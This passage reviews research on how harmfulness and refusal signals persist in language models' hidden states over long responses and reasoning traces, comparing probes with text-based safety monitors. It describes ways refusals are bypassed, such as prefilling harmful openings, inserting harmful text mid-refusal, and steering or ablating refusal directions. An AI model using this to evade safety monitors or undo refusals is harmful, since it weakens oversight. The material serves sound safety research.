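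The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. In the first version, cutting one attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model computes the next state, removed 94% of the effect. In the other version, no single connection accounted for more than 24% of the effect.

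Here the text and the cache disagreed, and the model usually followed the cache. Unlike in Vitenko's replay, the next step of the task required the edited information, so the cache may matter most for properties that the model needs to look up again. Whether harmfulness is one of them probably depends on what the model is doing. Harmfulness is useful for deciding whether to continue, but may not be for completing the next line of a recipe.

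Shih and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a steering vector comes to persist without the vector as computation moves through the layers. They added a vector to the last prompt token at one layer and subtracted it from the same token at a later layer. If the layers in between had turned the vector into an independent representation of the task, its effect should have survived the subtraction. For all 14 directions they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B or 18 to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B. The steering thus depended on the added vector through most of the layers. They made both changes at the same token, so the result is not evidence about whether the vector's influence fades from one token to the next.

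### Dilution of attention to the prompt

A token at depth t in the response can attend to the P prompt tokens and t response tokens. If it attended to all of them equally, the prompt's share would be P/(P + t). For a 100-token prompt, this share is one half at the 100th response token and 5% at the 1,900th.

*LaPA²* (2025) reports a similar decline in models that write with a prefix controlling sentiment or topic. With one such method, the second half of a 256-token text matched the requested sentiment 91.83% of the time, compared with 74.93% for the second half of a 512-token text. Attention to the prefix also fell as the text grew, but this evidence is correlational.

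*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) offers another explanation for why some models stop attending to early safety instructions. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The paper gives a mathematical argument, not experimental evidence, that this score decays with distance.

*LongGuard* (2026) tested the effect of length in models that classify text as safe or unsafe. As harmless text accumulated around an unsafe passage, the passage received less attention from the token at which the classifier gives its verdict. When the experimenters repeated the unsafe passage instead, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250. Length alone therefore does not cause the drop in attention, but distance could still play a part, since repetition presumably also places some copies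 closer to the end.

To find out what dilution does to the hidden states, Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, put the same human-written text after pairs of different prompts. The prompts in a pair differed by one word, were paraphrases or translations of each other, or had nothing in common. The difference between the hidden states, averaged over several continuations, shrank approximately as

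t^(−α),

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first few layers. The models were small (Pythia and Qwen2.5, up to 1.5 billion parameters), and the texts had at most about 2,000 tokens. Two unrelated prompts converged as fast as two that differed by one word, although they started further apart.

At α = 0.6, the difference loses a third of its size each time the depth doubles. Two classes of prompts that were 3σ apart at token 16 would be only about 0.25σ apart at token 1,024, and even a refitted probe's AUROC would drop from 0.98 to 0.57. Xiang also measured the total squared difference, which decayed a little more slowly. Some of the difference therefore survived in directions that varied with the text, where a single linear probe cannot use it.

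The prompt's influence can also reach a late token through intermediate ones. A response token absorbs information from the prompt, and later tokens then attend to that response token. Xiang calls this relay. It belongs to the cache route, since it occurs even when the text is identical. For a model with L layers, Xiang proves that under mild conditions the difference is at most

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t,

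so relay can slow the decay only by logarithmic factors in the long run. The constant C is so large that the bound says nothing about trained models at the lengths Xiang tested. In the trained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for about half of the remaining difference at around 1,000 tokens, though the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled, which makes that share hard to interpret.

Xiang then tested whether dilution causes the decay by raising the attention scores for prompt tokens by the logarithm of (visible tokens / prompt tokens), which cancels the prompt's shrinking share. In Pythia-160m, this lowered α from 0.56 to 0.11 in layer 6 and from 0.65 to 0.25 in layer 11. As a control, Xiang applied the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation, which lowered α to 0.34 in layer 6 and 0.53 in layer 11. Attention to the prompt thus has a causal role, but the control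 produced nearly half as large a drop in layer 6, possibly because the first tokens of the continuation carry relayed information about the prompt.

Attention weights are a poor measure of how much information from the prompt still reaches later tokens, because trained models direct much of their attention to a few tokens, such as the first one, that carry nothing specific to the prompt. Curves like those in *LaPA²* therefore can't show how much gets through. They are still relevant to the argument about distance. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Xiang found that attention to the prompt fell as 1/t on average up to 2,048 tokens, with swings of about 30%, and dilution alone would produce that average.

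In larger models, the prompt's influence may not vanish. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 animal themes and then recomputed the probability of every token under other prompts. Only the prompt differed, so it caused any change in these probabilities, acting through the cache. A reworded request for the poem changed them by 0.010 on average, and a request to rate the poem changed them by 0.034. The effect of the rating prompt declined over the 100 tokens examined, following a fitted curve that halves about every 84 tokens before levelling off near zero. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the effect of the rating prompt stayed above that of the reworded request.

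Xiang also had the models freely continue three sets of prompts, then used a classifier to identify the prompt from only a short window of the generated text. At 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it identified the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m. When different prompts were followed by the same continuation, the language difference in the hidden states had faded about as fast as a one-word change. The models kept writing in the prompt's language mainly because the text was already in it. If harmfulness works the same way, a probe applied late in the response should detect it better in harmful responses than in bland responses to harmful requests.

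### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, study the tendency of models to continue a text in the way it has begun. By their definition, a model p has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, for every text x in the set and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c.

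Beyond some point, in other words, each next token is almost certain given the ones before it.

They use this to explain why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. In the simplest form of such training, the model learns to reproduce refusals r to harmful prompts x by minimising

−Σₜ log p(rₜ₊₁ | x, r₁, …, rₜ).

The derivative of each term with respect to the correct token's logit is −(1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, training pushes that logit up with strength 0.95. If the refusal's 30th token already has a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01. An untrained model can complete a refusal once the refusal has begun, so it learns little from the later tokens.

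Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for all the model's weights. Past t_c, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the logits depend on the weights. Each training step therefore barely changes the late predictions, which remain predictable, so the next step barely changes them either. The proof covers a fixed number of sufficiently small steps. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

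The measured probabilities fit the assumption only loosely. Across 256 refusals and 256 harmful responses, the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token an average probability that rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5 rather than near 1. At 0.5, the proof's bound is too weak to rule anything out, and the push on the logit is still half its maximum. The argument explains why the model learns less from a late token than from an early one, but since there are far more late tokens, it doesn't explain why the model should learn almost nothing from all of them together.

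These probabilities do not separate the two routes, since the prompt was present throughout. Lyu and colleagues kept the prompt the same but inserted a short harmful passage partway through an otherwise normal refusal, then let chat models continue from there. The models often went on to write harmful content, even after a long stretch of refusal. The request and the earlier refusal were both still in the cache, so a few words of recent text had more influence than both. Training a model to return to its refusal after insertions at many positions made it much more resistant to them than training it only against harmful openings.

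## Harmfulness signals inside a single response

Safety training changes the start of a model's response much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this with 330 harmful instructions. They paired each instruction with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version that no longer refused such requests. They ran the pairs through two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, and through the base models behind them. At each position k they compared the next-token probabilities by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

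D(k) = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [p_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)],

where x is the instruction, y the harmful answer, and v runs over the vocabulary. D(k) is zero if the two models make the same prediction. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. A few opening words made even a base model look safe. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". When the experimenters instead supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

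Later work extended this test to much longer openings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that starting a response with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in several recent chat models. A Gemma-2-9B model trained on harmful openings followed by refusals, as Qi and colleagues had proposed, refused only 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. Safety training may have so little effect on late tokens because models tend to continue in line with the text so far.

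A small divergence at token 300 means that the chat model and the base model make nearly the same predictions for the next token. Both may still represent the text as harmful and continue it anyway, so finding out whether they do requires evidence from the hidden states.

### Reading harmfulness at an inserted header

Chat models process a conversation in a fixed template, where a few tokens called the assistant header mark the start of the model's turn. Zhang and colleagues inserted this header in the middle of responses and compared the hidden state there with the hidden state at the last written token.

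They recorded both states every 25 tokens in harmful and benign responses, up to a depth of 500 tokens. To get the header state, they temporarily added the header and read the state at one of its tokens, usually the one that names the assistant role. Their training set had about 600,000 such points, which matches 20 points from each of 30,000 conversations, so neither class should be over-represented at late positions.

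At depth 0, plots of the hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the two classes overlapping. As the response grew, the classes separated at the header token but became more entangled at the last written token. A linear probe on the header token reached validation accuracy above 99.5% in models from several developers, while probes trained on the last written token did worse at every layer. The token naming the role often gave the best result, and even the bare word "assistant" worked far better than a line break.

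The plots are weak evidence. They use t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Classes may overlap in the plot even when a plane could separate them in the original 4,096 dimensions. This can happen if they differ along a direction in which the states vary little. Overlap at depth 0 therefore doesn't rule out a usable signal. *ForeSight* (2026) tries to predict a response's harmfulness from the hidden states after its first token. The plots also can't show whether the separating direction stays the same across depths.

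The probe results are more informative about direction. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe on depths up to 500 tokens and applied it unchanged to harmful responses of up to 2,500 tokens, and it still flagged nearly all of them. If the direction at the header rotates with depth, it does not rotate enough to prevent detection. However, detection would also stay near 100% if all long responses, harmful or not, shifted towards the harmful side. The probe rarely raised false alarms on Gemma-2-9B's answers to ordinary test questions (at most 1.8% on any of seven benchmarks), but such answers usually end long before token 2,500.

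Zhang and colleagues trained a single probe for all depths instead of refitting it at each one, so the evidence doesn't show whether the harmfulness signal at the last written token fades or changes direction.

### Why a header token might gather the evidence

In the middle of a harmful answer, the model may not need to represent harm to predict the next word. At the header, the next word is the first word of a response, where safety training has taught the model to choose between answering and refusing. Signs of harm are useful for that choice, and the attention heads at the header can retrieve them from anywhere in the stored keys and values, including those of the harmful text that now precedes it.

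Two other observations fit this account. Zhang and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to follow several refusal-related features in Gemma 2. The features were almost inactive throughout a harmful passage and became strongly active at the inserted header. This was a single example, and the transcoder came from the base model rather than the chat model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reasoning text, where a harmfulness probe's AUROC falls and then recovers at the tokens that mark the start of the answer.

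The header also makes models refuse much more often. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B continue from a header inserted after 500 harmful tokens, it refused in 79% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 1.3% without the header. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the header, but over 95% of the time with it, even after 500 harmful tokens.

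Zhang and colleagues interpret this as unlocking a judgement that the hidden states already contain. But the header also recreates the situation at the end of the prompt, when the request is in context and a new response is about to begin. The model may form the judgement only then, from the stored keys and values of the request and the text. A monitor can use the signal in either case, but the header reading is only indirect evidence of what the model represents while it writes, because the header changes the computation being studied.

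Since models choose between answering and refusing at the header, the probe might also detect an upcoming refusal instead of harmfulness. Two results count against this, because the probe kept working when models became less likely to refuse. A DeepSeek reasoning model refused less reliably after an inserted header, yet the probe still detected nearly all the harmful responses. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmful answers, the probe still detected about 90% of them.

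### A stronger signal or more harmful text

The separation at the header may grow only because a longer harmful response contains more evidence of harm. In these experiments, every token up to the readout position belonged to the harmful answer, so the amount of harmful text increased with generation depth. The result at 2,500 tokens shows that the signal lasts while the harm continues, but not whether a harmful passage at token 50 would still be detectable after 2,000 harmless tokens. The falling attention that *LongGuard* found in safety classifiers gives some reason to doubt that it would. A direct test would keep the harmful passage fixed and lengthen the harmless text after it.

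The probe could also be separating the classes by writing style. The main text of *Any-Depth Alignment* describes the training responses as coming from two public datasets, but its appendix attributes all the harmful ones to a single jailbroken GPT model. No style is visible at depth 0 and more of it appears with every sentence, so a probe that detected style would show the same growing separation. The long harmful responses in the later tests also came from a jailbroken GPT model.

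Style can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used adversarial prompts to make Gemma-2-9B write harmful answers, and ran the probe every 25 tokens. The probe reduced the attacks' success rate from more than half to 2%, and flagged only 0.4% of the model's answers to XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts. Because one model wrote both the harmful and the harmless text, the probe detects more than authorship. But nobody knows how much of the original increase with depth would remain if one model had written all the training text.

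Classifiers that read only the text do nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues gave two of them, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 4, the same requests and the same 500 tokens of harmful answer.

| Method | Harmful responses flagged at depth 500, range over four datasets | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Header probe on Gemma-2-9B | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
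| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |

The words therefore contain almost all of the information the probe needs. On the safe prompts, the probe raised far fewer false alarms than Granite Guardian but only slightly fewer than Llama Guard 4. The text classifiers also had different training data, which could explain some of these differences.

A stricter control would train a text classifier on the same prefixes as the probe. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models represent upcoming story events, cuts the text at the character where it reads the hidden state and fits both predictors by the same procedure. Text classifiers can score close to probes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier that used only word frequencies in the responses came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes on Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03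 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B.

For harmful responses, the closest comparison is in *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which measured performance by F1, a score that combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, the small text classifier RoBERTa scored 0.80. Three existing methods that read hidden states at the last token scored between 0.24 and 0.69. *Kelp*'s own detector, which carries a memory from token to token, scored 0.85, so the hidden states were more useful than the text only when the detector combined many of them.

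Hidden states might still reveal harm earlier than the text does. *AERIC* (2026) compares a hidden-state monitor with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which reads the text as it appears. On harmful dialogue without openly toxic wording, the monitor's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.71 against 0.68 on one dataset and 0.86 against 0.82 on another, with overlapping confidence intervals. On a set of openly harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, the monitor flagged 57.5% within eight response tokens, while the text guard flagged 4.7%.

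This gap probably overstates the advantage. The measure counts an alarm on any harmful request as a detection, even if the model then refuses, when a guard that judges the response should not raise one. The experimenters also tuned the monitor's threshold to allow up to 10% false alarms but left the text guard at its default setting. The monitor's figure rose only to 64.4% between tokens 8 and 64, so most of what it detected was available almost as soon as the response began and may have come from the prompt.

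### Harmfulness at the written tokens

Studies that average over many generated tokens find a clearer signal than the last token alone provides. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states over the first 32 response tokens and estimated a new harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and benign continuations. They produced the harmful continuations by removing the refusal direction during generation.

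Chua and colleagues then examined three kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. At the end of the prompt, requests framed as role-play still projected onto the harmfulness direction, reworded requests fell on the harmless side, and requests disguised as code looked much like benign prompts. During the response, the first two kinds grouped with ordinary harmful requests, and the code-based kind moved part of the way towards them. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. Their plot is biased towards this conclusion because it shows each group at the response token where its projection peaked. The direction also separates harmful text from benign text, so it may partly reflect topic and vocabulary.

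Chua and colleagues also measured how much the harmfulness direction differs between prompt and response. In Llama, the two directions remained aligned at layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, their cosine similarity was only 0.19 at layer 12 (about 79 degrees) and 0.31 at layer 27 (about 72 degrees). In the simple model of signal strength and rotation, a 72-degree rotation would reduce a frozen probe's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.74. The measured angles are probably too large, because the team estimated each direction from about 300 examples per class and reports no baseline for estimation error. The two directions also come from different contrasts, one between requests and the other between answers.

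Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, tested a readout fitted only on prompts. They collected hidden states from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions and described each class by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a later hidden state, projected to a smaller vector z, the squared distance from a class is

d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

which counts a deviation as larger if it lies along a direction in which the class varies little. The risk score is the distance from the benign class minus the distance from the malicious one.

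At the end of a jailbreak prompt, this score was often in the range of benign prompts. It then moved towards the malicious range as the model wrote the harmful answer, while the average for benign responses stayed in the benign range. In Vicuna-7B the move began almost at once, and in Llama-2-7B it took more than 37 tokens. Liu and colleagues' detector, which was built on this score, typically caught attacks after 18 to 33 tokens, but it took about 86 tokens on average to catch attacks that hid the request inside nested fiction.

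Since the classes came from prompts alone, the directions that separate malicious from benign instructions must keep some of their meaning inside the response. This result doesn't contradict the large angles in Qwen, because the four models in the study were versions of Llama, Mistral and Vicuna. However, the score was not specific to harm. Without a language model to check its alarms, the detector had a false positive rate of 18.4% on harmless prompts, many of which mentioned sensitive subjects. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar weakness in probes that take the highest score over all tokens, which a single alarming word in a harmless exchange can trigger.

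Averaging may explain why these results differ so much from the entangled last token in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Liu and colleagues smoothed their score over windows of eight tokens and across eight layers. If the class means at a single token were only 1σ apart, the AUROC would be 0.76. Averaging over eight tokens with independent noise would reduce the noise by a factor of √8 and raise the AUROC to 0.98. Real noise is correlated across neighbouring tokens, so the gain would be smaller. But a signal that seems to have faded at the last token may still be present across the text, obscured at the end by the effect of that particular token.

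An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. When they replaced a simple network that reads the last token with one that updates a memory at every token, and changed nothing else, F1 on the WildGuard responses rose from 0.24 to 0.84. The improvement doesn't show whether harmfulness is present at every token or only at a few informative ones, since the memory could collect the signal in either case.

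### Refusal words in the logit lens

The logit lens could show whether a model comes close to refusing partway through a harmful answer, but no published study appears to track refusal words at successive points in such an answer. The available logit-lens readings cover refusals and the first few tokens of a response.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applies the lens to 17 responses in which a model refuses a harmful request. It tracks "sorry" at the third response token and the first word of the refusal clause, such as "cannot", at the seventh. At layer 18, neither word was the top prediction in any response. "Sorry" was the top prediction in 14 responses by layer 22 and in all 17 by the last layer, while the count for the clause word rose from 10 to 15 between the same layers. Both words thus emerge in late layers, but the paper notes that this does not show where the model decides to refuse.

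A low rank for refusal words at the start of a reasoning model's response can be misleading. *First Token Matters* (2026) compares harmful requests that the model eventually refused with others that it answered. In both groups, the deep layers lowered the rank of "I" and "Sorry" and raised words such as "Okay", which had a probability of 0.55 at layer 32 in one example. The lens showed how the model would begin its reasoning, which was much the same whether or not it later refused.

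Refusal words also carry only part of the safety information in the output probabilities. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses these probabilities to recognise harmful requests in six models. Refusal words alone worked poorly for Mistral and Qwen2-7B, and adding the probabilities of other informative tokens improved the results for all six models. A lens study that tracked only "Sorry" and "cannot" could miss the information in those other tokens in the middle layers.

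The inserted header is a natural place for such a study. If the model refuses right after it, a refusal word must already rank high in the last layer at the header's final token, because the lens gives the model's actual prediction at that layer. Readings at several layers could show how early that word appears, and whether it also appears at the written tokens. In Gemma 2, the refusal features were barely active during the harmful passage, which suggests that the lens would show little at those tokens.

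## Refusal and harm signals across long reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens and ends with a few fixed tokens that separate it from the answer. Traces are the best natural test of whether a signal lasts, because so much text lies between the request and the answer. A trace can also discuss a harmful request at length without fulfilling it, whereas each new sentence of a long harmful answer gives a probe more harmful text to detect. Researchers can cut a trace at any point, sample many answers from there, and compare the refusal rate with a probe's score at that point.

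### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusals. They ran each request, its reasoning and the closing tokens through the model, and read the last layer's hidden state at the final closing token. The 256 training examples were refusals of harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and ordinary answers to harmless prompts from UltraChat. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

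They then applied the frozen probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score. Because traces differ in length, they rescaled positions to run from 0 to 100. In models that did badly on safety benchmarks, the score for harmful requests rose gradually, plateaued during the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the closing tokens, a drop called the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse more reliably, had little or no cliff.

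The plateau was about as high in the poorly aligned models as in well-aligned models of the same family, and the cliff was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. Yin and colleagues conclude that these models recognise harmful requests and keep a strong intention to refuse during the reasoning, but that something suppresses this intention at the end.

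To find the cause, they took the update Δh that each attention head adds to the residual stream at the cliff, and passed it through the probe by itself:

score = w·Δh + b.

A small number of attention heads, scattered across the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Setting the output of about 3% of heads to zero brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, compared with 19% to 38% without intervention for two small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score at the last token.

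### Position effects in the curve

The probe was trained on a single position, so only the end of the curve matches its training data. A low score there is not surprising in models that often go on to comply. The plateau is more interesting, but it comes from positions the probe was not trained on. Ordinary reasoning tokens differ from closing tokens in many ways, and any difference along the probe's direction changes the score, whatever the model is about to do.

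Yin and colleagues report that the cliff appears for harmful prompts but not for benign ones. The closing tokens could still shift the probe's output equally for both, because the refusal score is a probability and can't fall much when it is already near zero. Suppose the probe's output before the logistic function is 2 for harmful prompts and −3 for benign ones, and the closing tokens lower both by 4. The refusal score then falls from 0.88 to 0.12 for harmful prompts but only from 0.05 to 0.001 for benign ones, so a plot would show a cliff only for the harmful prompts. Plotting the outputs before the logistic function would reveal such a shift. Closing tokens don't always lower the score, since some models have no cliff, but each model has its own probe, so a common shift remains possible in some models.

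The training classes differ in subject as well as outcome, because they include no harmful requests that the model accepted and no harmless ones that it refused. In the middle of a trace, the probe may therefore respond to a harmful subject, which is present whether or not the model later refuses. Zhao and colleagues found a similar switch from harmfulness to refusal between the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt. A plateau followed by a cliff could be the same switch on a larger scale.

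Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, avoided the problem of mismatched datasets. They sorted traces by whether the model finally refused, separately for harmful and benign prompts, and measured how far apart the two groups were at 100 points along the trace:

J(t) = ‖mean of refusals − mean of compliances‖² / (total variance within the groups).

In all four models tested, J was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and recovered at the end. This fits a plateau in the probe's scores that reflects the prompt's subject. If nearly all harmful prompts score high in the middle of the trace, the probe can't separate future refusals from future compliance there.

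The valley in J doesn't prove that information about the outcome fades. Traces tend to begin with the same few words, so the variance is low at the first token. Later tokens differ more between traces, which raises the variance and lowers J even if the two means stay equally far apart. A refitted probe could ignore much of that variance.

*First Token Matters* reports a drop in the refusal signal at the start of the trace rather than the end, in some of the same distilled models. The researchers derived a refusal vector v for each layer from an ordinary chat model of the same family, and averaged the projections h·v over all layers. On harmful prompts, the average projection in the reasoning models stayed fairly close to that in the chat models until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the projection dropped in the reasoning models but stayed high in the chat models.

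The opening word could explain much of this drop. Chat models often begin a refusal with "I'm sorry", while the distilled models usually open with a word such as "Okay" whether or not they later refuse. The projection in the 8-billion-parameter model also dropped on harmless prompts. The information can still be present when the projection is low. In their four models, Ri and colleagues could predict the final outcome from the hidden state at the first reasoning token with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95.

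The refusal direction may also change between the prompt and the reasoning trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) estimated one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the average over all reasoning tokens. The cosine similarity between the two was generally low in the four models they studied. They used different examples for each direction and gave no baseline for estimation error, so how much the direction changes is uncertain.

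Yamaguchi and colleagues found that both directions affected behaviour on prompts that all four models normally refuse. They scored compliance from 0 to 1. Deleting the reasoning direction from R1-Distill-Llama-8B raised its mean score to 0.89, while deleting the end-of-prompt direction raised it only to 0.29. In the other three models, the end-of-prompt direction had the slightly larger effect.

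### What the head ablation adds

Yin and colleagues chose heads that lowered the probe's score, so removing them was likely to raise it. The fall in harmful answers is stronger evidence, because the selection did not guarantee it. This fall links the probe's direction at the closing tokens to what the model does next, but it is not evidence about the plateau, because the tracing used only the position of the cliff.

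The ablation is also less specific than the tracing. It scales a head's output wherever the head operates, so it may have changed the reasoning text as well as the computation at the closing tokens. Yin and colleagues report no comparison with ablating an equal number of random heads, and don't say whether the altered models also refused more harmless requests. They warn that removing many heads can make generation collapse, and that models can partly compensate for lost components.

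### Where the outcome is settled

Resampling measures, without a probe, when the outcome becomes predictable. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace varied less than answers from different traces, so the prompt alone did not determine the chance of refusal. Holding the trace fixed reduced the average standard deviation of the compliance score from 0.21 to 0.11 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 0.105 to 0.065 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B.

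Part of this reduction is a statistical artefact, because small samples often miss rare outcomes. If one answer in ten complied regardless of the trace, the standard deviation would average about 0.27 in samples of 25 answers but only 0.17 in samples of five. This effect alone could explain the reduction in Qwen3-8B, but not in GPT-OSS-20B. The results for individual prompts are clearer than the averages. For one request about identity theft, two of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces led to full compliance in every sampled answer, and three led to refusal in every one.

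Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected 32 such prompts for each of two models, cut the traces after each sentence, and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. The compliance score averaged 0.98 when the trace began with "trying to figure out" how someone might commit identity theft, but was 0.00 when it began with "someone is asking me" how to do so. The same openings had similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became predictable more gradually.

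Ri and colleagues sampled answers from partial traces for a broader set of prompts. They measured variation as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the answers from one partial trace. This value is 1 for an even split and 0 when all answers agree. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in every model, including GPT-OSS-20B. This is consistent with the gradual pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in that model, because they had deliberately picked prompts on which different traces led to opposite outcomes.

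The text of a trace can be misleading about when the model settles on refusing or complying. Ri and colleagues had language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal or compliance, and looked for places where the trace switched from one to the other. In about 74% of these switches, at least 95% of the answers sampled just before the switch already agreed with each other.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a refusal cliff at the end of its reasoning, but on contested prompts its opening sentences often determine whether it refuses, so the decision probably doesn't happen at the cliff. However, an outcome can be predictable before the model would act on it. An opening sentence may reliably lead to reasoning that ends in compliance, even though the model would still refuse if forced to answer immediately. That would explain why cutting the reasoning short made refusals more common.

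*First Token Matters* also changed the opening directly. Forcing the word "Safety" as the first token reduced the rate of harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the distilled Qwen model. Adding the refusal vectors at that token reduced the rates to 7% and 15%. A trained embedding placed at the end of the prompt lowered them further, to 2% and 5%, but one trained for the front of the prompt made the models no safer. These interventions show that the start of the reasoning has a large causal effect, but forcing a word changes the text as well as the hidden state.

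Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effects of hidden states and written reasoning on refusal in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Steering the hidden states reversed 39% of refusals when the written reasoning stayed fixed, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model rewrote it under steering. With the rewritten reasoning in place, 48% of this last effect remained after the steering stopped. Refusal thus depends on both the hidden states and the text, and a probe applied late in the trace may be detecting what the model wrote earlier.

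### Predicting the answer before the reasoning ends

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained a probe on this kind of resampled data. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and labelled the hidden state at the sentence's last token by whether the answer was safe. All the prompts were harmful, so the probe could not succeed by separating harmful requests from harmless ones, as the refusal-cliff probe could.

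After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe. Some of this information may come from the prompt, since some harmful requests are more likely to elicit refusals than others. First-token probes succeeded in Ri and colleagues' study, which suggests that much of the information is available before any reasoning.

Chan and colleagues also compared the probe with monitors that read the reasoning text. On traces of about 500 tokens from s1.1-7B, a small open reasoning model, the probe's F1 for identifying safe answers was 0.69 to 0.74 on three benchmarks. The best text monitor scored 0.52 on two of them and 0.65 on the third. Human readers and GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 traces. The probe's advantage was less consistent in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where it had the higher F1 (0.58 against 0.52), but a harmfulness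 classifier that read the trace paragraph by paragraph had higher average precision across thresholds (0.61 against 0.54).

### Scores that jump from token to token

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's final answer would be harmful. They tracked the probe's score through the prompt and the reasoning in seven models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. When they applied the probe to one token at a time, its score changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

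Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for mean pooling and 0.925 for max pooling. These figures combine four kinds of training data. Averaging over the seven models for each kind separately shows that the last-token probe's weakness depends heavily on how it learned:

| Training data | Last token | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and response in a template about harmful content | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
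| Response alone in a similar template | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Existing messages in the model's chat format | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The model's own reasoning, labelled by its final answer | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Training the probes on the model's own reasoning halves the gap between the last token and max pooling, from an average of 0.205 to about 0.10. Much of the last-token probe's poor result therefore comes from applying it to text unlike its training data. The remaining gap could come from token noise or from information that the last token lacks. Pooling also covers the prompt, so a pooled probe can rely on the harmful request itself, even if the signal in the reasoning is weak.

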